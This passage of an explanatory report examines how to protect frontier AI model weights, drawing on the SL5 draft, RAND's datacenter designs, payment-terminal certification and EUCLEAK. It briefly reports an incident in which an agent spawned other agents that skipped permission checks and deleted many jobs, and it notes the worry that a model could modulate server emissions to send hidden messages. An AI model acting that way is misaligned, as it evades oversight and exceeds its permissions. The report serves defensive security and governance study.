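- **Discarded accelerators** keep their identity keys, so the developer should remove them from its list of approved devices before they leave the building.
- **Repaired accelerators** have been out of the developer's sight and need the same tests as new ones. It would be safer to use them for work that doesn't involve protected weights.

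Controlling scrap does less to stop attackers from practising, because they can buy the same hardware.

### Few suppliers, and changes no seal would show

In 2021, US federal agents raided the Florida offices of PAX Technology, a Chinese manufacturer with more than 60 million payment terminals in use in 120 countries. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) linked the raid to reports that PAX's systems might have been involved in cyberattacks on American and European organisations. A raid doesn't prove wrongdoing, but no shop could have found out whether its terminals were involved by checking serial numbers and looking for broken seals. Customers who depend on the same manufacturer also share the consequences of anything that goes wrong there.

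Developers of frontier models have few accelerator suppliers to choose from. The SL5 draft recommends using several suppliers where feasible, and other precautions where the market doesn't allow it. But a second supplier doesn't always make theft harder. Suppose that each supplier has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. For two network encryptors in a row, a thief has to defeat both:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

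If a developer instead runs the same model on two makes of accelerator, each make handles a full copy of the weights, and the thief needs only one:

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

Buying from two suppliers would help the developer keep working after sabotage or a shortage, but it would almost double the chance that a compromised supplier exposes the weights.

The hardest changes to find are those inside the chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing could add a backdoor that bypasses all its other security mechanisms. The case and seals would be intact, and weighing the device wouldn't reveal the backdoor. If the attacker had changed the design itself, every chip would have the backdoor, so comparing chips wouldn't reveal it either. The acceptance tests could also miss it, because they check whether the intended features work, not whether the chip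 has others.

Developers therefore have to rely on the people who design and make the chips. The draft requires background checks on outside staff who work on critical hardware. The US government's Trusted Foundry program could help with some components, but private companies can use it only if they are government contractors.

If all this fails, an attacker with a backdoor would still have to get the weights past the draft's limit on how much data can leave a Weight Enclave.

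## Protecting the building instead of the box

A thief who gets into an accelerator still has to get the weights out of the building. A developer can therefore make a room or datacenter the security boundary instead of sealing every server. Banks already do this to some extent, since the PCI rules let a manufacturer sell an HSM that relies partly on a controlled room for protection.

Protecting the building avoids some of the problems with sealed enclosures. Air can cool the servers normally, and a technician can replace a broken part without setting off an alarm that erases the keys. But everyone who enters the room is inside the security boundary, and walls don't stop data from leaving through a permitted cable.

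### Rooms and networks in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues published the SL5 draft in March 2026 for a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The draft puts the weights inside several layers, from the outside in:

1. The SL5 Network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, an arrangement known as an air gap. Staff use it to develop, train and run models inside the company. It can span several sites.
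2. Red Zones are hardened rooms. Every computer on the SL5 Network has to be in one, including the computers in researchers' offices.
3. Weight Enclaves are isolated segments of the network for systems that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave must be in a single facility.
4. Shielded racks hold the servers that process the weights.

Red Zones follow the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous soundproof barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from following an authorised person in. The rules also ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones. The ban would cover a recorder like the one in OpenAI's conference room, but staff would still need to search for hidden devices to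 enforce it.

Computers give off weak radio signals, which a state may be able to use to extract secrets. The racks must reduce these signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model could vary its servers' emissions to send messages. They haven't decided whether racks inside a shielded room need the full 100 decibels.

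Cables that carry a Weight Enclave's data out of a Red Zone need hardened, alarmed conduit, even if the data is encrypted. In the British payment terminals, the line to the customer's card was neither encrypted nor physically protected.

Red Zones also have motion sensors and alarms on the entrances. Guards must respond within five minutes if secrets are accessible in the room, or within 15 if they are locked in approved containers. In five minutes, an intruder with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy 37.5 gigabytes, less than 4% of a terabyte. Guards responding to an alarm could therefore stop the theft before it finished, whereas an inspector who found a broken seal a week later would be too late.

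The draft doesn't specify how much physical separation a Weight Enclave needs. It might have its own rack, room or building.

### Who can go inside

Only staff at the highest of the draft's five levels can enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Staffing one room around the clock would take 336 person-hours a week, more than eight full-time jobs. Red Zones include offices, so if the developer applied the rule literally, a researcher at any lower level would need an escort to sit at a desk in one.

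Staff accept more obligations as their access increases:

| Level | What staff agree to |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Keep information confidential and accept monitoring |
| 3 | Report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Give notice of travel and follow the two-person rule |
| 5 | Follow special procedures for handling weights and accept restrictions after leaving the company |

Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the person and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

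A private company can't vet people as thoroughly as a government can, and the law may also limit how closely it can monitor its staff. Thiergart and colleagues list California and Illinois as places where those limits are unresolved, which affects their own example of a remote office in San Francisco.

### A speed limit on outgoing data

Weights are so much larger than keys that limiting how fast data can leave helps protect them, which wouldn't work for keys. Thiergart and colleagues require hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave to enforce such a limit. An attacker who controlled every computer inside still couldn't send data out any faster, even if nobody noticed the attack.

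Suppose the limit is 10 kilobytes per second. Sending a terabyte of weights would take

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 10,000 bytes per second = 100,000,000 seconds ≈ 3.2 years

while a 32-byte encryption key would take

32 bytes ÷ 10,000 bytes per second ≈ 3 milliseconds

Other limits change both times in proportion:

| Limit on outgoing data | One terabyte of weights | One 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|
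| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.3 microseconds |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 32 microseconds |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 3.2 milliseconds |
| 1 kilobyte per second | 32 years | 32 milliseconds |

These limits are only examples. The draft leaves each developer to choose its own limit based on the size of its model and the threats it faces.

Advanced attackers often go undetected for years, so a limit that makes the theft take 3.2 years isn't obviously strict enough. But to finish in that time, the thief would have to use the entire connection, leaving no capacity for the developer's own data. A thief who used a tenth of it to avoid attention would need 32 years, and the model would be obsolete long before then.

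The limit also has to cover every route out of the enclave. It doesn't affect someone who walks out with a storage drive, so the developer still needs the escorts, locked doors and shielding.

### Why the key still needs an HSM

An attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key, which is too small to protect by slowing down the connection. To make stealing a 32-byte key take 3.2 years, the developer would have to limit outgoing data to about one byte every 36 days.

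Encrypted copies of the weights may be much easier to get than readable ones. Developers can keep them in ordinary cloud storage, and the SL5 draft allows couriers to carry them between sites on encrypted drives. NVIDIA has published a design in which the developer delivers an encrypted model to a customer's own datacenter. The customer then has the whole encrypted model, and the developer relies on attestation and protection of the key to keep it unreadable.

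The key therefore needs the same kind of protection as a bank's master key, including tamper-responsive hardware, dual control and a small set of carefully checked commands. Erasing the key can help even after someone steals an encrypted copy of the weights. A developer that learns of the theft can encrypt its own weights under a new key and destroy every copy of the old one. If the thief hasn't obtained the old key by then, the stolen copy is useless. Switching to a new key without destroying the old one isn't enough, because the old key would still unlock the stolen copy.

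The company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, for tying weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. The demonstration therefore didn't test whether the hardware could keep a key from an attacker.

### When a model produces too much

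The speed limit works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that a developer needs other controls if it doesn't hold.

At about six bytes per English word, 10 kilobytes per second is roughly 1,700 words per second. That is enough for about 400 people reading continuously, so it might suit a research team that mainly asks questions and reads the answers.

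Automated research could produce far more. Suppose 10,000 AI agents each write 50 words per second. Together, they produce

10,000 × 50 × 6 bytes = 3 megabytes per second

A limit high enough to let all of this out would also let out a terabyte of weights in less than four days. This is a problem for the draft, because its main purpose is to protect companies whose models do AI research.

But much of this text doesn't have to leave the enclave. A developer can remove the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, combine many results into one, or send out only a short experimental plan for a less capable model to carry out. If 1% of the agents' output had to leave, the limit could be 30 kilobytes per second, and sending out a terabyte would take about a year. The developer could also move the systems that need the most data into the enclave, but it would then have to secure more software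 there.

### RAND's datacenter for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a building that would have to meet SL5 and would be used only for inference, which means running finished models. Because nobody would train models or do open-ended research there, the designers could leave out many features that an attacker might exploit.

RAND divides the system into strictly separated parts, which makes it harder for an intruder who takes over one part to reach the others. RAND also uses data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction. A simple diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor at the other, so no software fault can make it send data backwards.

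A diode can carry questions to the model without giving the weights a way out. But the answers need an outgoing link, and the weights could leave through it too unless something limits or checks what it carries. Making that link one-way stops an attacker from using it to send commands in.

One-way links are inconvenient because the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived. Most internet services rely on such replies, so the separate parts need special protocols for exchanging messages. RAND calls for formal verification of these protocols, which is a mathematical proof that they behave as specified. The proof can miss anything engineers leave out of their description, as in the formal analysis of HSM commands. But a few fixed message types are much easier to describe completely than a general-purpose network.

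The two designs suit different work:

| | SL5 draft | RAND's inference datacenter |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Developing, training and running models inside the company | Running finished models |
| Connections | No outside network; several sites can be linked | Limited, with one-way links |
| Software near the weights | Can change after testing and signing | Fixed |
| People | Vetted staff and escorted visitors | Restricted physical access |

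RAND acknowledges that the restrictions on connections, software and physical access make its design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software gives attackers fewer chances to install a malicious update, but it makes a newly discovered flaw harder to repair.

Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young had presented a similar approach in March. Their *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026) compares the datacenter to a factory, with restricted physical inputs, custom equipment and as few people on site as possible. The design can operate intermittently, so its users must tolerate delays.

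Comer and Young see little benefit in starting with a general-purpose datacenter and adding security controls. The SL5 draft is closer to that approach, since Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a set of additions to NIST's standard list of controls. Companies that already follow the list can adopt it more easily. The draft also leaves more software and people to secure, but a company that needs to do research can't remove as much as RAND does.

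### What isolation costs

Researchers on an air-gapped network can't download a new program or dataset directly. Outside data must first go to a physically separate staging area, where automated tools look for material designed to corrupt or manipulate a model. People then review at least some of what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues say that current methods can't reliably detect such material when the attacker is sophisticated, so the screening would delay developers without fully protecting them.

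The rules also affect people's lives outside work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues on how to protect research ideas, warns that stopping highly capable states could require limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some measures could need government support and years of preparation. Researchers with a choice of employers might prefer a company with fewer restrictions.

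Training across several sites would be especially difficult. Accelerators repeatedly calculate a gradient, which is a list of adjustments to the weights, and combine their results, usually every few seconds. For a model with a trillion weights, a gradient stored at two bytes per weight is two terabytes. Sending it once at 10 kilobytes per second would take more than six years.

Couriers would have to carry the gradients on drives instead. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange them once a day for some kinds of training, but they recognise that distributed training might not be feasible. A developer that can't get enough electricity for all its accelerators at one site would then have to choose between a smaller training run and weaker security.

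Public services are an even poorer fit, because customers can't connect to an air-gapped network. Even without the air gap, the speed limit would do little. A service that gives a billion 300-word answers a day sends out 1.8 terabytes of text. A limit that allows this would let a thief take a one-terabyte model in just over 13 hours. Dividing the service among 100 enclaves, each with its own copy of the model and a hundredth of the limit, would stretch the theft to about 56 days if the thief had compromised only one of them.

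A company could keep its best model inside the SL5 Network and sell access to a weaker one. That would be expensive if customers wanted the best model. If the company also ran the best model's weights on an ordinary cloud service, a thief could steal that copy instead.

### What Anthropic has published about its own protection

Anthropic already limits how much data can leave its systems, although its protections fall well short of SL5. Its current security standard is called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, and Anthropic explained its approach to meeting the standard in a 2025 report. A commentary on the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists ten controls:

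- limits on outgoing bandwidth
- approval by two people for access to weights
- a list of programs that may run
- physical security keys for logging in
- approval of individual devices
- restrictions on where cloud storage can be
- hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts
- separation of networks
- central monitoring for unusual activity
- rejection of sensitive operations from unapproved locations.

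Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten protections without identifying which six. That withholds useful details from attackers, but outsiders also can't tell how complete each protection is.

The company designed these protections to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws, and says no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. It also expects protecting the weights to get harder as it adds computers from providers with uneven security, and as its efforts to prevent misuse of its services make stealing the weights more attractive.

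The same commentary describes an incident that shows why monitoring has to cover activity inside the boundary. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was outside the monitoring system gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because of the deletions. Anthropic thinks the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The incident didn't involve theft of weights.

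### What exists in late 2026

In May 2026, Anthropic said in its public safety roadmap that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security restrictions and was running work on it to measure how much the restrictions reduced productivity. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future" and had begun adding some of the necessary controls to its working systems.

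The prototype tests whether people can work under the restrictions. Anthropic didn't concentrate on corresponding physical security, so the prototype doesn't test whether a building can keep out a state attacker. In October, as the company prepared to operate more of its own datacenters, it added physical datacenter security to a broader set of improvements due by July 2027.

RAND is more optimistic and says developers can build its proposed inference datacenters today with proven technology. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's doubts, since running a finished model for a few users is much easier to isolate than a whole research programme. But RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so its proposal is still some way from a working building.

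Official guidance is also at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), released in July as a draft for public comment, contains only basic recommendations. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from a US think tank, found that the most widely used security standards were not written with AI training in mind. The SL5 draft is only at version 0.1.

Companies are already building the datacenters that these rules would apply to. IAPS warns that the datacenters aren't on track to withstand attacks by advanced states, and that adding security later is more complicated and expensive than building it in from the start. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes another report, which found that neither existing datacenters nor AI companies are secure enough to stop states from stealing weights.

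Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. The SL5 task force's target is 2028 or 2029, so the models that most need SL5 would lack it for at least several months, and possibly more than two years.

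## Who tests the protection and who bears the loss

People who depend on a payment terminal can't test it themselves, so they rely on a certificate. Outsiders are in a similar position when they want to know whether a developer's model weights are secure. How far they can trust a certificate depends partly on who pays for the tests and who suffers if the tests miss something.

### How a terminal gets approved

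A new terminal goes through several hands before a customer uses it:

1. The manufacturer chooses a laboratory from an approved list and pays it to test the terminal.
2. The laboratory compares the terminal with the industry's requirements and writes a report.
3. An industry body decides whether to approve the terminal. In 2008 this was Visa or APACS, the British banks' trade association. Today it is the PCI Security Standards Council.
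4. Shops buy or rent an approved terminal, usually through their bank.
5. The customer types a PIN into whichever terminal the shop has.

The customer has no say in any of this but may have to pay if the terminal fails. Drimer and colleagues reported in 2008 that European bank customers generally lacked the legal protection Americans had, and that banks routinely accused fraud victims of carelessness or even complicity. Economists call this moral hazard, where someone takes less care because others bear part of the cost.

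Laboratories also have an incentive to charge little and test leniently, because manufacturers prefer the ones that do. The bodies that license laboratories could prevent this by revoking the licenses of careless ones. As far as Drimer and colleagues could tell, none had ever done so, for fear of undermining confidence in the whole system.

Customers had sometimes disciplined the manufacturers. After the 2006 fraud at its petrol stations, Shell stopped using its terminals for PINs, and their supplier, Trintech, sold its terminal business. But by 2008 two manufacturers appeared to control most of the market, and many banks offered shops only one make.

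### Five organisations and their answers

When Drimer and colleagues sent out their findings in November 2007, they asked to see the evaluation reports. They also asked whether the two terminals would lose their approval and whether the laboratories would lose their licences. Most of the answers came three months later, shortly before the BBC broadcast the attack:

| Organisation | Role | Response |
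|---|---|---|
| Ingenico | Made one of the terminals | Didn't answer the questions |
| Verifone | Owned the maker of the other | Said the matter was for APACS, Visa and GCHQ |
| Visa | Approved both terminals | Didn't reply, but downloaded the paper |
| APACS | Approved the Ingenico terminal | Defended the evaluations and kept its approval in place |
| GCHQ, a British intelligence agency | Ran the Common Criteria scheme in Britain | Said it had never certified the Ingenico terminal |

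GCHQ's answer was surprising because APACS had said the Ingenico terminal passed a "Common Criteria" evaluation. Common Criteria is an international scheme for testing security products. In each participating country, a government-appointed body oversees the laboratories and checks their work before it certifies a product. The reports on certified products must be public.

APACS used the scheme's name and one of its licensed laboratories without the scheme's oversight. It approved the terminal on the basis of a secret report and refused to name the laboratory or even the country that had licensed it. Drimer and colleagues found that GCHQ knew nothing about the terminal.

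GCHQ objected only if someone falsely called a product "Common Criteria Certified", so anyone could call a product "Common Criteria Evaluated". Few shopkeepers would have known the difference, and the scheme's own website listed its certified products under the heading "List of evaluated products". The researchers had even seen banking experts tell a court that a terminal was "certified".

The secrecy also protected the laboratory. APACS said that only the body that had licensed the laboratory could punish it, but wouldn't name that body. The licensing body probably didn't know about the evaluation, because it had taken place outside the official scheme.

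The laboratory may not have been simply careless. If Drimer and colleagues were right to doubt that a cheap terminal could protect the card line, the requirements were impossible to meet. An honest laboratory would then have had to fail every terminal, and manufacturers would have had little reason to hire it again.

### Paying outsiders to find mistakes

Manufacturers had offered more than 200 types of terminal for sale in Europe by 2008, but this evaluation was the first to be published openly. Shops were afraid to help researchers in case their banks retaliated. Criminals could get terminals more easily by setting up fake shops.

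Drimer and colleagues proposed a reward for anyone who found and responsibly disclosed a flaw in a certified product that the public had to rely on. The reward would be $10,000 at one of the scheme's middle levels of assurance and $100,000 at the next level up. The body that licensed the laboratory would pay, so careless laboratories would cost their regulator money.

Researchers can't buy AI accelerators as cheaply as old terminals. MIRI estimates that each accelerator costs about $55,000, including its share of the rack, so a reward scheme would probably also have to lend researchers the hardware.

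A reward can't compete with what a state might pay for the same flaw, but it could attract people who would never sell to a state. Only one of them needs to find the flaw for the manufacturer to start fixing it.

### EUCLEAK and 80 evaluations

The Ingenico terminal had avoided official oversight. A later failure involved chips that went through the official scheme many times.

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) examines secure elements, small chips designed to keep secret keys safe even if an attacker has the device. One of these chips, made by the German company Infineon, is inside the YubiKey 5, a small device people use to prove their identity when they log in to websites.

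To sign a message, the chip generates a secret random number and uses it in a calculation. Anyone who learns that number can work out the chip's private key. How long the calculation took depended partly on the number, and Roche could measure that time from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. This kind of unintended leak, called a side channel, exposed the secret without anyone breaking into the chip or giving it a forbidden command.

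An attacker needed only a few minutes with the device, although they had to open its plastic case first. The equipment cost about €10,000. Roche used a better oscilloscope for the YubiKey, which added about €30,000, but he was confident the cheaper one would have been enough. Finding the attack was much harder and took him two years of intermittent work.

Roche says the chips and the flawed software had passed about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024. His chart of the chip families adds up to 77 evaluations, and his list of individual certificates adds up to 83. Every evaluation was at one of the top two of five levels of vulnerability testing.

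However, the figure assumes that every version of Infineon's software had the flaw. Roche demonstrated the full attack on two products and found strong evidence of the same weakness in two newer ones. Infineon did not clearly confirm or deny that all versions were affected.

GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), an entry in a database of security flaws, shows that the problem also affected an HSM, the YubiHSM 2 with firmware older than version 2.4.0.

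### Why so many evaluations missed it

If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one of 80 would find it is

1 − 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 98%

The evaluations were probably not independent of one another. Many covered new versions of similar chips, and laboratories may have relied on earlier results or shared the same assumptions.

One shared assumption appears in a 2020 paper, quoted by Roche, that considered this type of calculation safe because nobody had published an attack of this kind on it. A laboratory that tested only for known attacks would have passed the chip every time.

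Roche also had less information than the laboratories, whose evaluators can read the chip's source code. He had to work out what the software did from its emissions. Public certificates and government oversight would have solved some of the problems with the Ingenico terminal, but they were no substitute for an outsider who had time to question what everyone else believed.

The official scheme responded better than APACS had. Roche told Infineon and the French and German certification bodies about the flaw on April 19, 2024, and Infineon had a working fix by July 26, about 14 weeks later. Roche published his findings on September 3. NinjaLab, the French company he works for, said at the time that, as far as it knew, the fix had not yet been certified. A buyer who needed a certified chip might therefore have had to keep using the flawed version until the fix was certified.

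BSI, the German cybersecurity agency, later issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. BSI also said German identity cards were not vulnerable. It left manufacturers to tell their customers about flaws and updates, because the chips it certifies usually reach the public inside other companies' products. The owner of such a product might never learn which chip is in it.

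### Did certification make fraud harder?

Supporters of certification can reasonably say that it sets a minimum and was never meant to stop every attack. The PCI Security Standards Council also revises its requirements and lets approvals expire, and manufacturers can use firmware updates to fix some flaws after a sale.

Expiry and revision mainly affect what people buy next. YubiKeys don't accept firmware updates, and Roche says most devices with the flawed Infineon software will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them. He still advises people to keep using them, because they protect against fake login pages, which are a much more common threat than attacks that use an oscilloscope.

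It's harder to tell whether tighter standards have reduced fraud. Chip cards made counterfeiting less common within Britain, but criminals moved to places abroad that still accepted magnetic strips. Total counterfeit fraud on British cards in the first half of 2007 was 37% above the 2006 figure. We can't tell from these numbers what terminal certification achieved, because they measure the whole card system and fraud might have risen faster without certification.

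Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND had the same difficulty when they studied US security rules for other businesses, such as power companies, chemical plants and hospitals, in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025). There was too little public data for them to say which system of rules gave the best security.

They did find good evidence that independent checks are better than taking companies at their word. US health regulators at first relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves, then audited a sample and found widespread failures. The Department of Defense let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. The department now requires many of them to hire an outside assessor.

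But outside checks can also be poor. Mitch and colleagues cite a study of the scanning tools that check whether businesses follow the card industry's data security rules. Some tools missed known flaws, and businesses received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

AI developers have even less information to learn from. Banks can count fraud every six months and see roughly whether it is rising. Thefts of frontier weights would be rare and might stay secret for years, so a long period without a known theft would be weak evidence that a standard worked.

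### No agreed test for an AI datacenter

A laboratory can't certify a datacenter until someone decides what it should test. FAI, the Foundation for American Innovation, compared widely used security standards with the needs of a datacenter that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. Many of the existing controls still apply, but it found several gaps:

- **Traffic inside the datacenter.** Ordinary security tools inspect data at chosen points in a network. The fast links between accelerators have no such inspection points.
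- **Checkpoints.** Developers regularly save a copy of a model during training so that they can recover from a failure. Each copy is portable, and existing standards don't cover its protection well enough.
- **Radio emissions.** Outside classified facilities, datacenter standards rarely recommend sufficient protection.
- **Incidents.** The industry has no common vocabulary for events such as theft of weights or sabotage of a training run, which makes it hard to compare reports from different companies.

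FAI concluded that developers must either treat these buildings as ordinary datacenters or invent their own controls, and that others have no consistent way to assess them. It recommended starting with NIST's existing controls and adding what AI needs. The SL5 draft does this, but it is voluntary, and the task force behind it can't make developers follow it.

NIST published its own draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026 and took comments until September 25. Private companies can use it voluntarily. It covers the computing environment, meaning how people get access to the machines, manage them, run models and store data. It doesn't cover the building, power and cooling, supply chain or staff, so a datacenter could follow all of its advice and still have poor physical security. NIST says a related project will cover these areas.

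The draft is also too general to serve as a test. For example, NIST recommends confidential computing to hide data from a datacenter's operator, but sets no minimum resistance to attacks by someone with physical access to the server. A testing laboratory would need such a minimum to decide whether a machine vulnerable to the cheap memory attacks of 2024 and 2025 should pass.

NIST recommends monitoring compliance continuously, because a traditional audit captures a single moment while AI systems change constantly. This would improve on payment certificates because it could catch an operator who switches a protection off after the auditor leaves. It wouldn't catch a flaw like EUCLEAK, because the affected chips were working as their designers intended.

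### Four ways to organise the checks

Mitch and colleagues set out four options for the United States. They offer them as illustrations and don't recommend one for all circumstances.

| Option | Who sets the rules | Who checks | Main penalty | Expected security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | A regulator created by Congress | Government inspectors and testers | Fines or a halt to training or deployment | High |
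| Approval for federal use | Federal agencies | An outside assessor | Loss of approval to supply the government | Medium |
| Industry certification | A group of AI companies and other interested parties | An outside auditor | Loss of the certificate and bad publicity | Medium to low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Each company, with government help | No compulsory check | None | Low |

Industry certification is the closest to the payment system. Companies would understand the technical problems and might take rules they helped write more seriously. But they would also have a reason to keep the rules easy, since members might leave a strict group. The card industry can make approval a condition of taking part in its payment networks, whereas an AI developer doesn't need its competitors' permission to run a model.

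Mandatory government standards would apply to every developer of high-risk models, with the strictest rules for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Even this option is meant to reach roughly RAND's security levels 3 and 4, so it would not guarantee level 5.

Government regulators have problems too. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of staff investigating breaches of US health privacy rules fell by 30%, while complaints and incidents rose sharply. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and its power to enforce security rules at those plants expired in 2023. AI would be easier to supervise in one respect, because there are only a few frontier developers to inspect.

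### Paying the tester and publishing the results

Under the first option, government employees would do much of the testing, so developers couldn't shop around for a lenient laboratory. The two options with outside assessors could recreate the payment industry's problem if each developer chose and paid its own assessor. Instead, all developers could pay into a fund, and the body that runs the scheme could assign the assessors. An assessor would then have less to gain from pleasing the company it was testing.

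Publishing every detail of a test would help attackers, but the public could still learn who did the test, when, which attackers the testers assumed and whether the developer passed. None of this would show a thief how to get in, yet APACS had kept even the laboratory's name secret.

Mitch and colleagues suggest a compromise for the government option. The regulator would publish a yearly report on common weaknesses without naming companies, and separately name those that failed to comply. Employees could report violations confidentially, with legal protection from retaliation. Employee reports would help with failures that an inspector can't easily see, such as a two-person rule that staff routinely ignore.

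### When approval is too expensive to withdraw

APACS didn't withdraw its approval of a terminal that sold online for under $20. A regulator would face much stronger pressure to keep an accelerator approved if several companies depended on it. Replacing a large fleet could cost a developer billions of dollars, and the few other suppliers might not have enough to sell.

A regulator could restrict the approval instead. The PCI rules already approve some HSMs only for use in controlled rooms. An accelerator with a newly discovered weakness could keep its approval for ordinary work but lose it for protected weights, or keep it only in buildings with stronger guards. Such restrictions would be easier to enforce if the rules set them out before anyone found a flaw.

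Repair deadlines also need to reflect how quickly the secret can be stolen. In the government option, a developer might have 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one. Those deadlines are reasonable for many companies, which need time to test a change, but a thief with a fast connection could copy a terabyte of weights hundreds of times in 30 days. For serious failures, a safer rule would require the developer to move the weights off the affected machines at once and allow 30 days for the repair.

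### People who have no contract with anyone

A cardholder can complain to a bank, but if someone used a stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients would probably have no contract with the developer, the chipmaker or the laboratory that tested the chip. They might never find out that the attacker used a stolen model. Mitch and colleagues expect the public to bear most of the loss from such misuse, which gives developers too little reason to prevent it.

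An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose a security measure costs $50 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 3%. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. The measure is worth

to the developer: 2% × $1 billion = $20 million a year

to everyone, including the developer: 2% × $10 billion = $200 million a year

A developer that considered only its own losses would reject the measure, even though it prevents four times as much harm as it costs. The law could change this by making developers pay for the harm a theft causes. In this example, the measure would pay for itself only if the developer expected to lose at least $2.5 billion from a theft. But victims would have to prove where the attacker's model came from, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt the developer before it paid them.

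A fine for not having the measure avoids both difficulties, because nobody has to wait for a theft. Mitch and colleagues give 2% of yearly revenue as an example of a cap on fines, which would be $200 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. After counting its own $20 million benefit, the developer would save $30 million a year by leaving the measure out. It would therefore pay to comply if the yearly chance of a full fine were above

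$30 million ÷ $200 million = 15%

In their design, however, the regulator would first give the company time to correct the failure and fine it only if it didn't. A company could then save money by waiting for an inspector to notice a failure before fixing it, so the regulator would need either frequent inspections or a separate penalty for known failures that the company didn't report.
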